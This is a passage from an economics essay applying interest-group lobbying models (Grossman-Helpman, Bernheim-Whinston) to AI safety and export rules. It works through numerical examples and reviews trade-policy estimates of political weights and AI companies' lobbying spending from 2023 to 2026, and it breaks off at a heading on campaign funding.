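The idea of truthful offers comes from Bernheim and Whinston's *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), which studies auctions where each bidder names a price for every option the seller might choose. They proved that whatever the other bidders do, a bidder has a truthful strategy that does at least as well as any other. The bidder can start with its best strategy and keep its offer for the option the seller would choose. It can then change its other offers so that any option it pays for leaves it exactly as well off as that one. If this change leads the seller to switch to another option, the bidder loses nothing.

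Bidders can also settle on offers that are not truthful. In one of Bernheim and Whinston's examples, two bidders compete for an object that the seller can split in two. The best split is worth 12 to the bidders together. But if each expects the other to bid only on the whole object, neither has a reason to bid on a part, and one of them buys the whole object, which is worth 8 to him. Similarly, if developers and compute providers each expected the other to pay only for killing a bill, neither might offer anything for a compromise that both preferred. However, Bernheim and Whinston show that only truthful outcomes are stable when bidders can talk to each other, which companies that share lobbyists and trade associations usually can.

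A more practical objection is that lobbyists don't give senators a price list for every version of a bill. Song's *Protection for Sale* (2008), which shares its main title with Grossman and Helpman's article, lists this among the model's unrealistic features. The weights don't depend on the price list, though. Goldberg and Maggi's *Protection for Sale* (1999), which tests the model on US trade barriers, replaces the auction with bargaining in which the government and the organized groups maximize their joint gain, and it arrives at the same policy. The model also requires groups to keep their promises after the government has acted. Tung and Yang's *Repeated Protection for Sale* shows that the truthful outcome can last when the government and the groups deal with each other repeatedly.

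The government in the model need not be corrupt. Grossman and Helpman's later paper, *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, studies two parties that compete for seats and need both votes and campaign money. Each party ends up acting as if it maximized a weighted sum of the welfare of informed voters and of interest-group members, so the weights can come from the ordinary need to pay for a campaign.

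### A worked example

Suppose a government is choosing the stringency, s, of a safety rule, where s = 0 means no rule. In this invented example, the rule costs developers 6s and compute providers 2s, and the public gains 12s − 5s², all in billions of dollars. The public's gains grow more slowly as s rises, because the first tests the rule requires catch the worst dangers and later ones mostly delay useful products.

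A tiny increase in stringency benefits the public at a rate of 12 − 10s and costs the industries 8. If the government values every dollar equally, it makes the rule stricter until the two are equal:

12 − 10s = 8, so s = 0.4

Now suppose both industries have organized and a is 4. Their losses have a relative weight of 1.25, so the cost counts as 8 × 1.25 = 10:

12 − 10s = 10, so s = 0.2

If a is 2, the relative weight is 1.5 and the cost counts as 12. Then 12 − 10s = 12, so s = 0 and the government adopts no rule, even though the public would gain more from one than the industries would lose.

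| Relative weight of industries | Value of a | Rule chosen | Public's gain | Developers' loss | Compute providers' loss | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinitely large | s = 0.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.25 | 4 | s = 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 2 | s = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a fairly small difference in weight eliminates the rule because the industries' costs are large compared with the public's gains. If the public gained 30s − 5s² instead, the equal-weight rule would be s = 2.2, and a relative weight of 1.5 would reduce it only to 1.8. The values of a used here are also low by the standards of trade research. Goldberg and Maggi's estimate for US trade barriers implies that a was about 49, which would put s at 0.38 in the original example.

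The last column shows Becker's point about waste. Lowering stringency from 0.4 to 0.2 saves the industries 1.6 and costs the public 1.8, a waste of 0.2. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0 saves the industries another 1.6 but wastes 0.6. Peltzman's prediction that the industry never gets everything fails in the bottom row because it assumes that the first small concession costs the industry almost nothing. Here, every increase in stringency costs the industries the same amount, including the first.

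#### What the industries pay

If the two industries bargained as a single group with a = 4, they could get the weaker rule for half of what it would save them. Moving from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces total welfare by 0.2, which the government counts as 0.8 because it multiplies welfare by a. The industries would have to contribute 0.8 ($800 million) to make up for that, and they would save 1.6 ($1.6 billion).

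Other ways of bargaining would split the gain differently without changing the rule. Goldberg and Maggi note that the model therefore makes no simple prediction about the size of contributions. Two industries could have the same effect on a rule while spending very different amounts, so we can't infer political weight from a lobbying budget alone.

#### Equal weights, unequal influence

Developers and compute providers have the same political weight in this example but different influence. The government would choose s = 0.25 if only developers had organized, and 0.35 if only compute providers had. Developers move the rule three times as far from 0.4 because they lose three times as much from each increase in stringency. A group with a lot at stake can influence a rule heavily even if the government values each of its dollars no more than anyone else's.

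The basic model can't give two organized groups different weights. Bernheim and Whinston show how to do so when one group can reward an official at lower cost than another. For example, a company might be able to offer a retiring regulator a job that costs the company little but that the regulator values highly. Suppose each dollar developers spend is worth $2 to the government, while a compute provider's dollar is worth $1. With a still at 4, developers have weight 6, compute providers 5 and the public 4. The rule falls to s = 0.05.

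If the public organized too, every group would have weight 5, and the rule would return to 0.4. In Grossman and Helpman's model, being organized is an advantage only when other groups are not organized. An advocacy organization that represented half the public, and half the public's gains, would raise the rule from 0.2 to about 0.31.

### When groups disagree

The two industries may want different rules. If the safety rule requires heavy testing, which developers have to run on rented computing power, compute providers gain 2s instead of losing 2s. With equal weights, the government would choose s = 0.8. With a at 4 and only developers organized, it would choose 0.65. If compute providers organize as well, it would choose 0.7. The two groups' influence partly cancels out, so the rule depends on the difference between their stakes.

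With truthful offers, developers still contribute 0.45, and compute providers contribute 0.05 to stop developers from getting an even weaker rule. The move from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers total welfare by only 0.05, which the government counts as 0.2, so after receiving 0.5 in contributions it comes out 0.3 ahead. Bernheim and Whinston find more generally that the decision-maker receives more when bidders' interests conflict more. When bidders are dividing up a fixed sum, the decision-maker collects all of it. Both sides can therefore spend heavily on a bill even if it changes very little.

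Research on trade gives some support to the idea that opposing groups offset each other. Eicher and Osang (2001), in *Politics and Trade Policy*, found that protection depended on the relative size of contributions for and against it, as well as on whether a lobby existed. Gawande, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Heterogeneous Districts, Interests, and Trade Policy*, argue that US tariffs stayed low in the early 2000s because exporters, who wanted access to foreign markets, counterbalanced manufacturers who wanted protection. In the standard model, low tariffs would instead suggest a government that cares little about contributions. Chip designers and American developers could similarly offset each other over limits on chip exports.

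Gawande and colleagues also object to treating the government as a single decision-maker with one set of weights. In their model, tariffs result from bargaining among members of Congress, each of whom weighs the interests of a particular district. A group could have a high weight in a few districts but a low one nationally.

#### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Splitting the developers in the first example into two groups shows what the model predicts when a rule helps large developers at the expense of small ones. Large developers gain 2s because the customers they win from struggling rivals are worth more than the cost of compliance. Small developers lose 8s. Together they still lose 6s, so the rule with equal weights is still 0.4.

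If a is 4 and only the large developers have organized, the government chooses s = 0.45, which is stricter than the rule that maximizes total welfare. Small developers bear most of the cost, so the safety law acts as the kind of barrier to entry Stigler described. If the small developers and compute providers also organize, the rule falls to 0.2. With the same a, the government can therefore set a rule that is too strict or too weak, depending on which companies have organized.

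In an intermediate case, large developers and compute providers organize but small developers don't. The government then chooses 0.4, because the large developers' gain cancels out the compute providers' loss. An observer who saw only the rule might conclude that the government had weighed everyone equally.

#### Favors in another form

*Protection for Sale* models a government that can help industries only through trade policy. *Efficient Choice Among Domestic and Trade Policies in the Grossman-Helpman Interest-Group Model* adds production subsidies. In a small economy that can't affect world prices, the government then helps organized industries entirely through subsidies and leaves imports and exports untaxed. Tariffs and subsidies both raise producers' incomes, but a tariff also makes consumers pay more, so it wastes more for the same benefit to producers. Organized industries end up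 with more support than they would under trade policy alone, because helping them costs everyone else less.

For AI, this suggests that a government eager to please developers might give them tax credits and fast data-centre permits while keeping safety rules fairly strict. Researchers who looked only at the safety rules would then underestimate the developers' weight. The prediction holds only if the government can offer a less wasteful favor, and industries don't always want one. Grossman and Helpman point out that lobbies may sometimes prefer to receive income through trade policy, even though more efficient means exist. One reason is that lobbies can compete so intensely for direct payments that the government collects most of the gains.

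### Models of AI rules

Formal work on AI regulation often leaves out the political weight of interest groups. In Qiu, Laufer and colleagues' *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a regulator announces how open a model must be to qualify for a legal exemption, and a developer decides how much of its model to release. The paper doesn't model lobbying over the threshold. Its model can predict how companies would respond to a rule, but not explain why a government chose it.

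Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe more ways for companies to affect policy. In their framework, a government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the government decides whether to step up enforcement, and companies may finally leave the market. A government might not regulate at all because of regulatory capture, low perceived harm or high enforcement costs. They also expect countries to compete for AI investment, which gives companies some of the power that Lindblom described. But they assign no numbers to the groups' interests, so their framework can't be used to estimate how much the threat of leaving would change a rule.

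Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026) apply Grossman and Helpman's approach directly in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*. Their organized group is health-care providers, such as radiologists, who earn fees for reviewing scans. A policymaker decides how widely to pay for care that uses AI and how many paid human reviews to require, so as to maximize the providers' gain plus λ times the value to patients.

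Providers support AI that prepares images or takes measurements, because it saves them time while they keep their fees, but AI that reads scans without a human takes those fees away. In one example, the full savings from assistance are worth 0.25 per case and the fees eventually lost are worth 0.5. Providers gain at first, but as AI improves they eventually lose 0.25 per case and oppose its use. If they can influence how widely the policymaker adopts AI but not the number of reviews, adoption stops even though further use would still benefit patients. If they can influence both, the policymaker requires more reviews than patients would choose to pay for, which partly compensates providers and leads to wider adoption.

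The number λ measures something different from a, though the two look alike. Grossman and Helpman's total welfare includes the organized group, so the group's relative weight is always above 1. Fooken and colleagues apply λ only to patients and count payments to providers as a cost. If λ is 4, a dollar to providers has a quarter of the weight of a dollar to patients. With a at 4, Grossman and Helpman's formula would give it 1.25 times the weight. Fooken and colleagues' benchmark is the policy that is best for patients alone, so they would still count any effect of the providers' interests as a departure from it.

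Fooken and colleagues assume λ rather than estimate it. They also assume that providers are the only organized group, so the companies that build the AI don't lobby in their model. This may be a reasonable simplification for health care, where payers and professional bodies negotiate many of the rules. A model of frontier AI rules would need to treat at least developers and compute providers as separate groups, and researchers would have to estimate each group's weight.

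## Can political weights be worked out from the rules a government adopts?

Economists can estimate political weights by the inverse method. They assume that a government chose the best rule according to its own weights, then work out which weights would make that rule the best. Similarly, if a shopper pays $3 for coffee when tea costs $1, coffee must be worth at least $2 more to her than tea. But this inference holds only if she knew about the tea, and it doesn't explain why she prefers coffee.

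### Working backward from one rule

The safety rule in the worked example costs developers 6s and compute providers 2s, and the public gains 12s − 5s², all in billions of dollars. Let the public's weight be 1, the developers' weight d and the compute providers' weight c. The government tightens the rule until the public's gain from a tiny increase in stringency equals the industries' weighted loss:

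12 − 10s = 6d + 2c

Someone who knows the weights can solve this equation for s. A researcher using the inverse method sees s and tries to solve for the weights. If the government adopted s = 0.2, the left side is 10, so

6d + 2c = 10

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has many solutions. Both industries could have a weight of 1.25, as in the original example. Developers could instead have a weight of 1 and compute providers 2, or developers 1.67 and compute providers 0. The researcher can't tell whether the government values a compute provider's dollar twice as much as the public's or not at all, which economists call an identification problem.

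Equal weights could also produce this rule if the government expects less benefit from it. Suppose officials think dangerous failures are rarer than the researcher does, and so believe the public would gain only 10s − 5s². With every weight at 1, they would tighten the rule until 10 − 10s = 8, which again gives s = 0.2. A government that favors industry can therefore adopt the same rule as one that weights everyone equally but expects fewer dangerous failures.

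If the government adopts no rule (s = 0), the researcher learns even less. The researcher can infer only that the first small increase in stringency didn't seem worthwhile to the government, so 6d + 2c is at least 12, but it could be 100.

### What has to be true for the method to work

This inference works only if the government chose its best rule from a full range of options. Suppose a legislature can only copy a neighboring state's rule of s = 0.2 or do nothing. The public gains 2.2 from that rule, so the legislature would pass it as long as the industries' weighted loss, 0.2 × (6d + 2c), was less than 2.2. Any weights that keep 6d + 2c below 11 would fit, including equal weights. A researcher who wrongly assumed that the legislature could choose any value of s would conclude that 6d + 2c was exactly 10.

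The researcher must also know how the rule affects each group. Strictly speaking, this means the effect officials expected when they chose the rule, even if they were wrong.

The groups must also be distinct. If compute providers own shares in developers, some of the developers' losses fall on compute providers. Moving a loss of 1s from developers to compute providers changes the equation to 5d + 3c = 10, which has different solutions.

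Finally, the weights can be worked out from the written rule only if officials enforce it as written. If legislators pass s = 0.2 but expect the regulator to enforce it as if it were 0.1, then 6d + 2c is 11. If the two industries have equal weights, each weight is 1.375 instead of 1.25.

Researchers using this method get little warning when one of these assumptions fails, because any rule between 0 and 1.2 in this example fits some set of positive weights. They would have to infer negative weights, and so could notice a mistake, only if the rule were above 1.2, where even the public would prefer a weaker one.

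### Estimates from trade policy

Most research that uses the method on Grossman and Helpman's model concerns trade. A government sets import barriers for many industries, so a researcher can compare a hundred or so choices by the same government instead of relying on one. The model predicts how the tariff should vary among them:

t/(1 + t) = [(I − h)/(a + h)] × (x/ε)

Here t is the tariff rate, I is 1 for an organized industry and 0 for any other, and h is the share of the population that organized industries represent. The industry's domestic output divided by imports is x, and ε measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises. As before, a is the weight of total welfare relative to contributions.

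An industry with a large output gains more from a higher price, so it will pay more for a tariff. A tariff also wastes less when there are few imports and buyers don't react much to the price. Suppose an organized industry produces four times as much as the country imports, a 1% price rise cuts imports by 2%, and h is close to zero. The predicted tariff is then 100% if a is 4, but only about 4% if a is 50. Researchers therefore infer from low trade barriers that the government puts a lot of weight on welfare.

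#### US import barriers in 1983

Goldberg and Maggi applied this formula to 107 American manufacturing industries. The model describes a government that acts alone, but the United States negotiates its tariffs with other countries, so they looked at other barriers, such as quotas and antidumping duties. They measured protection by the share of an industry's imports that faced at least one such barrier, which averaged 13%. They counted an industry as organized if its campaign contributions exceeded a threshold.

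The pattern of barriers broadly matched the model. Goldberg and Maggi estimated that welfare had a weight of 0.981 to 0.986 in the government's objective and contributions had the rest, which puts a, the ratio of the two weights, between about 52 and 70. (Rounding the welfare weight to 0.98 gives the value of 49 used earlier.) Their working paper had put the ratio between 50 and 88. If a is 70, the government values a dollar to an organized industry only 1.4 cents more than a dollar to anyone else. The estimates were still precise enough to reject the idea that the government cared only about welfare.

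These numbers depend on how well the researchers measured protection. For example, a limit on Japanese car imports raised prices about as much as a 60% tariff would have, but only 7% of car imports counted as covered. To allow for this, Goldberg and Maggi tried doubling and tripling their measure of protection. Tripling it lowered the weight on welfare, *a*, only from about 70 to 52, so such an error couldn't explain the high weight.

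Barriers might also have been low because lobbies represented nearly everyone. Goldberg and Maggi estimated that they represented 84% to 88% of the population. Being organized is an advantage only over people who aren't, so with few people left out, the government could set low barriers even if it cared a lot about contributions.

Facchini, Van Biesebroeck and Willmann (2005), in *Protection for Sale with Imperfect Rent Capturing*, showed that the choice of policy measure affects this explanation for low trade barriers. A tariff brings in government revenue, but a quota may let foreign exporters keep the extra money that buyers pay. Allowing for this, they estimated that the US government kept 72% to 75% of that money. The estimated share of the population in lobbies fell so far that they ruled it out as the reason for low barriers, but the estimated weight on welfare stayed high.

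#### How much the estimates differ

Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000), in *Is Protection for Sale?*, also tested the model on American trade barriers from 1983. Their results imply a value of 3,175 for a, according to a list of estimates in Cadot, Dutoit and colleagues (2013), *Endogenous Tariffs in a Common-Agency Model*. The same list gives 43 for Australia, from McCalman, and 76 to 104 for Turkey, from Mitra, Thomakos and Ulubasoglu.

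Such values are hard to believe because *a* is also the number of dollars an industry must pay the government for every $1 of waste that its protection causes. If *a* were 3,175, American industries would have had to pay $3,175 for each $1 of waste. Damania and Fredriksson suggested that lobbies pay less because an official might lose office before keeping a promise, which would make the measured value of *a* higher than the true one.

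Cadot and colleagues got a much lower value of *a* for India, 3.09. They had no data on Indian campaign contributions, so they predicted each industry's tariff as if no industry had organized, then counted the 13 of 80 industries with tariffs well above the prediction as organized. This method is somewhat circular, since an industry that has a high tariff for some other reason will be counted as organized. *India's Trade Policy For Sale* (2003), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, Cadot, Olarreaga and Grether, had put *a* at 5.

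Descriptions of the Indian research disagree about whether welfare or contributions get more weight. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, report that a 2005 version gave welfare the lower weight. The introduction to the 2013 article also gives contributions a weight 31% higher than "other elements of" welfare. But if a is 3.09, a dollar of welfare counts about three times as much as a dollar of contributions. The 31% is probably the extra weight given to organized industries over everyone else, because (1 + 3.09)/3.09 is about 1.32. Anyone comparing estimates has to check which of these two ratios each estimate refers to.

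Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, estimated *a* for 54 countries from their tariffs between 1988 and 2000. They assumed that every industry had organized but that lobbies represented almost none of the population. The estimates ranged from 0.06 for Nepal to more than 50 for places with almost no tariffs, such as Hong Kong and Singapore. Richer countries and those with less perceived corruption generally had higher values. This pattern makes the ranking more plausible, though corruption may also affect tariffs in ways the model leaves out.

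| Study | Country | Value of a | Weight of an organized industry's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gawande and Bandyopadhyay | United States | 3,175 | 1.0003 |
| Mitra, Thomakos and Ulubasoglu | Turkey | 76 to 104 | 1.01 |
| Goldberg and Maggi | United States | 52 to 70 | 1.01 to 1.02 |
| McCalman | Australia | 43 | 1.02 |
| Cadot and colleagues | India | 3.09 | 1.32 |
| Gawande and colleagues | India | 2.72 | 1.37 |
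| Gawande and colleagues | Nepal | 0.06 | 17.7 |

The last column compares the weight of a dollar to an organized industry with the weight of a dollar to people outside any organized group. Some of the differences in the estimates are between countries, but that can't explain the gap between the two American studies, which examined the same year. The two estimates for India are close despite opposite assumptions about how many industries had organized, which is somewhat reassuring.

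Kee, Olarreaga and Silva, as described by Imai and colleagues, found an even lower American figure. They compared the money that foreign lobbies spent seeking lower US tariffs with the tariff revenue the government gave up, and concluded that the government valued contributions five times as much as welfare, so a was 0.2. Most other studies use contributions only to decide which industries have organized, if they use them at all. Lobbies spend little compared with what tariffs are worth to them, but this doesn't directly affect those studies' estimates of a.

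#### Whether a good fit supports the model

Imai and colleagues tested whether the standard method could find protection for sale where none existed. They simulated an economy in which the government sets a quota once an industry's imports pass a certain level, but only if the industry has organized. Nobody offers the government money for a quota, and the government doesn't weigh contributions against welfare. When they analyzed the simulated data in the usual way, they still got results consistent with Grossman and Helpman's model. The high values of a estimated from real data might therefore come from a much simpler process, in which case they wouldn't measure political weights.

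In a later survey, *Is Protection Really for Sale?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2008), the same economists objected that most studies only check whether their estimates have the signs the model predicts, without testing the model against a clear alternative. They also criticized using a contribution threshold to identify organized industries, because in the model an organized industry that faces heavy import competition may contribute very little. A threshold would misclassify that industry as unorganized and distort the weights. Their 2010 paper, *A Quantile-based Test of Protection for Sale Model*, avoided this problem with a test that needs no data on which industries have organized. Using Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's data, they found no evidence for the model.

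Another weakness is that the formula predicts a negative tariff for unorganized industries, meaning that the government would subsidize competing imports. *Empirical evidence on the Grossman-Helpman model* points out that industries classified as unorganized actually receive protection. Researchers may have misclassified them, or governments may protect industries for reasons other than contributions.

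### Weights without a theory of lobbying

A newer approach doesn't specify how groups influence the government. In *Why is Trade Not Free?*, Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025) assume only that the government couldn't change its tariffs to benefit some Americans without harming others. This would be true if lobbies bought the tariffs, if candidates used them to attract swing voters, or if officials sympathized with certain workers.

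The economists built a model of the US economy to estimate how a small increase in imports of each product would affect the earnings of people in each state and industry. They then looked for the weights that best explained the tariffs of 2017. If tariffs are highest on products whose imports would hurt clothing workers, for example, the government is acting as if it values clothing workers' income highly. Before relying on the model, they checked its predictions against what happened to workers during the trade war with China that began in 2018.

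People who worked in clothing, vehicles and metals had the highest weights, averaging 138% above the national mean. Geography mattered much less. The three states with the highest weights, Florida, Vermont and Wyoming, were only 7.5% above average, and people in swing states did not have significantly higher weights. Favoring some people over others explained 32% of the variation in tariffs. Whether an industry lobbied explained about a fifth of the variation in weights.

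These differences are much larger than the 1 or 2 cents on the dollar that Goldberg and Maggi's estimates imply. The studies cover different years and types of barriers, but the gap may also be partly because Goldberg and Maggi's model allows only two weights, one for organized industries and one for everyone else. A few heavily favored industries would be hard to detect within the organized group.

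The approach is more flexible, but it can't show what caused the weights. Clothing workers might have a high weight because their industry lobbies well or because voters feel sorry for them. Adão and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict how a new limit on campaign contributions would change tariffs, because they have no model of how contributions affect weights.

Any study of a single policy could miss unequal weights if the government favors some groups in other ways. Adão and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis, accounting for subsidies and income taxes, and got similar weights.

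The approach would be harder to apply to AI. A government may restrict imports to prevent pollution or some other harm, but Adão and colleagues don't measure most of these motives. They assume the motives are unrelated to which workers gain from a tariff, which may be reasonable when few tariffs exist to prevent such harms. But preventing harm is the main purpose of an AI safety rule, so a researcher can't leave it out. The inferred weights would depend heavily on how much harm officials expected the rule to prevent.

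### A safety regulator

Pesticide regulation is a closer comparison, because it also requires officials to weigh a danger to the public against a cost to business. In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (1992), Maureen Cropper and four colleagues studied the US Environmental Protection Agency's reviews of cancer-causing pesticides from 1975 to 1989. The agency decided whether to ban each use of a pesticide or let it continue. The law required the agency to balance risks against benefits, so its files contained estimates of both.

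The researchers estimated how a pesticide's risks and benefits changed the chance of a ban. They couldn't look for the point where the agency stopped tightening a rule, because a ban either happens or doesn't. A ban was more likely when the risks were higher and less likely when the benefits were larger. Comparing the two effects showed that the agency acted as if preventing one case of cancer among workers who applied pesticides was worth about $35 million in lost benefits from the pesticide.

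The study also found that bans were less likely when growers' organizations submitted comments and more likely when environmental groups did. This is better evidence of influence than a weight alone, because it connects the decision to something the groups did. But environmental groups may have chosen to comment on pesticides that the agency was already inclined to ban, which would make their comments look more effective than they were.

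Without the agency's files, a researcher studying the bans would have had to guess how risky officials believed each pesticide was. If officials had thought a pesticide caused ten times as many cancers as the researcher assumed, the researcher's estimate of the value they placed on preventing each case would have been ten times too high.

### What a second rule adds

Economists studying trade and pesticides could compare many decisions, and the worked example shows why this helps. Suppose the same government also sets a limit on chip exports, with a strictness of e. Developers gain e because their foreign competitors get fewer chips. Compute providers lose 6e in sales. The public gains 8e − 5e² in national security. The government tightens the limit until

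8 − 10e + d = 6c

The weights that fit the safety rule equally well now lead to very different export limits.

| Developers' weight | Compute providers' weight | Safety rule | Export limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.175 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 1.67 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.97 |

If the researcher sees an export limit of 0.65, the developers' weight must be 1.5 and the compute providers' weight 0.5. If the limit is 0.175, both weights must be 1.25. The export limit helps because it puts the burden on a different group. Another safety rule that put a burden of 3 on developers and 1 on compute providers for each unit of stringency would add no information, because it would divide the burden in the same proportions as the original rule.

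Once the researcher knows the weights, they can estimate a group's influence by setting its weight to 1, the same as the public's, and recalculating the rule. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, doing this for developers raises the safety rule from 0.2 to 0.5. The difference of 0.3 is the developers' influence, provided that their extra weight came from something they did or could do, such as lobbying or threatening to leave.

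Working out the weights requires knowing the effects of each rule. Suppose developers supplied the figure of 6s for their losses, while officials knew the real figure was 4s. The same two rules, s = 0.2 and e = 0.175, would then imply a weight of 1.83 for developers and 1.35 for compute providers, instead of 1.25 for both. By exaggerating their losses, developers would have made themselves look less favored than they were.

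### Low weight or low belief in the risk

Even with a second rule, a researcher may not be able to tell what officials believe. Suppose a government gives everyone a weight of 1 but thinks the public will get only 80% of the benefits that the researcher expects from each rule. It then expects the public to gain 9.6s − 4s² from the safety rule and 6.4e − 4e² from the export limit, so it chooses s = 0.2 and e = 0.175. A government with the researcher's beliefs would choose the same rules if it gave both industries a weight of 1.25.

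Studying more rules of the same kind wouldn't help, because counting 80% of the public's benefit at full weight gives the same result as counting all of it at 80% weight. If a government consistently doubts the dangers of AI, a researcher who assumes it shares the usual estimates will always find that it favors industry. Conversely, a government that favored industry but greatly feared AI might look neutral.

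A rule whose benefits nobody disputes could separate the two explanations. Suppose the government sets a charge, p, on the power that data centres use and passes the money on to households. The charge costs compute providers 4p, and the public gains 6p − 5p², mostly through lower electricity bills. A government with equal weights would set p at 0.2, whatever it believed about AI risk. If it gave compute providers a weight of 1.25, it would set p at 0.1. A charge of 0.2 would suggest that the weak safety rule came from doubts about the danger, as long as the government gave industry the same weight in both decisions.

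Researchers can also look for direct evidence of what officials believed. If a legislator stopped supporting strict AI rules after a company offered to fund her campaign, and no new evidence about the risk had appeared, a change in her weights is more likely than a change in her beliefs. But a developer can also influence a rule by persuading officials that its models are safe. This changes their beliefs and not their weights, so even a perfect estimate of the weights would miss this part of the developer's influence.

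### The data on AI rules

To estimate weights for AI, a researcher would need many decisions by the same government, and the split of the burden between developers and compute providers would have to vary across them. The researcher would also need to know how strict each rule was, what each group stood to gain or lose from it, what benefits officials expected and how strictly they planned to enforce it.

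The rules are public, and some of their terms, such as reporting deadlines, fines and computing thresholds, are easy to measure. But there are far fewer rules than the 107 industries in Goldberg and Maggi's study, and they aren't independent. California's SB 53, Utah's failed bill and the FRONTIER Act in Congress all use the same computing threshold, so counting each as a separate choice would exaggerate the amount of evidence. The rules also come from different governments. A researcher can't combine California's safety law with a federal export limit to solve for one set of weights, because California and the Commerce Department may value the same company's dollar differently.

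Data on costs are patchy. Anthropic's prospectus gives its revenue and spending on computing power. Those figures would help estimate what a delay would cost the company, but not how long a particular test would delay a model. The assessment of costs and benefits that the European Commission published with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act predates the duties for general-purpose models, which were added in later negotiations. Export licensing records show how many chips the government has approved for sale to China, but estimating Nvidia's gains from those approvals would also require knowing how many chips will ship.

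The public benefit that officials expect from a rule is the hardest part to find out. The pesticide researchers had an agency's own estimates of cancer risk for each decision. Legislators who vote on an AI safety bill usually don't write down how likely they think a disaster is or how much they think the bill would reduce that chance, and two legislators who vote the same way may disagree about both.

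Amendments to a bill in a single legislature may be the most promising source of data. Each amendment gives legislators a choice between two versions that differ in only a few ways, and some amendments affect developers and compute providers differently. A researcher could ask legislators or their staff what effects they expected from each amendment before the vote, and ask companies' engineers, as well as their lobbyists, what it would cost. Each yes-or-no vote would still only limit the range of possible weights, so the researcher would need many votes to narrow it.

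## What lobbying and campaign money shows

Officials rarely record what they expect from an AI rule, but the United States keeps detailed records of political spending. Organizations that lobby the federal government must report their lobbying spending every quarter, and political committees must report what they raise and spend on elections. Spending alone isn't enough to calculate a political weight in Grossman and Helpman's model, but these records help show which groups have organized, something the model takes as given.

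### Lobbying totals from 2023 to 2026

AI developers were newcomers to lobbying in 2023. Anthropic, which registered to lobby that year, spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter, compared with Meta's $5.1 million (Axios, 2023). OpenAI spent $380,000 in all of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to company filings cited by Infobae (2026).

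The table shows quarterly spending in millions of dollars. Starred figures are quarterly averages calculated from yearly or half-yearly totals, and the rest are for the third quarter.

| Company | Role | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Developer | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | Developer | At least 0.05 | Under 0.9* | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | Developer | 0.1* | About 0.7* | 1.53 |
| Google | Both | 3.0 | 3.6 | About 3.3* |
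| Microsoft | Both | 2.3 | 2.0 | About 2.5* |
| Nvidia | Compute provider | 0.16* (2024) | About 1.2* | 2.15 |

The 2025 figures for the largest companies come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and those for Nvidia and OpenAI come from Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, which gives the table's upper limit for its 2025 spending. For 2026, Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Google's and Microsoft's come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

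Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia account for most of the growth. The older technology companies were already spending heavily before frontier AI rules existed. Amazon, for example, spent $4.3 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $4.4 million in the same quarter of 2025.

Whether AI developers or compute providers spend more depends on how one classifies companies that are both. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the tech industry, published a list of spending in the first quarter of 2026, compiled by Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. Three developers, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, spent $9.7 million between them, and Nvidia, a compute provider, spent $1.3 million. Counting Google's parent company and Microsoft as compute providers raises that group's total to $8 million. The list omits Amazon, whose usual spending would put the compute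 providers ahead.

No comparable total exists for the public. The tallies by Issue One and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, cover companies. Advocacy groups file the same reports, but counting their spending as the public's would require deciding which groups speak for the public. AARP, which represents older Americans, spent $3.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, more than Google did. Some of that lobbying concerned age discrimination by AI hiring tools, but most of the money probably went to other issues.

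### Why the totals conflict

Press reports give two figures for the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026. The lower figure, $5.8 million, is the sum of the amounts in the three companies' filings. The higher figure, $7.5 million, comes from POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the definition in the federal lobbying law. The tax definition includes attempts to influence state legislation and appeals to the general public, which the lobbying law leaves out, but it covers contacts with fewer executive-branch officials. Nvidia's $2.15 million and Anthropic's $2.11 million therefore don't show which company lobbied Washington more.

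But the choice of method can't explain why two people adding up the same three filings would get different totals. POGO also seems to have counted more in the previous quarter. Its reported growth of 23% implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the companies' own figures add up to about $4.6 million. Perhaps POGO included the income that outside lobbying firms reported from these clients. Companies' own totals normally include those payments, so adding them would count some money twice. The $5.8 million figure is safer because anyone can trace it to the filings.

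A larger problem is that a filing lists the topics a company lobbied on but gives only one total for all of them. Meta's $5.9 million covers children's online safety, privacy and taxes as well as AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work in 2025 at almost $130 million, but any such estimate depends on how the analyst divides fees for work that covers several topics. Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals are easier to interpret because nearly everything they lobby on concerns their AI business.

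### Who paid for the election campaigns

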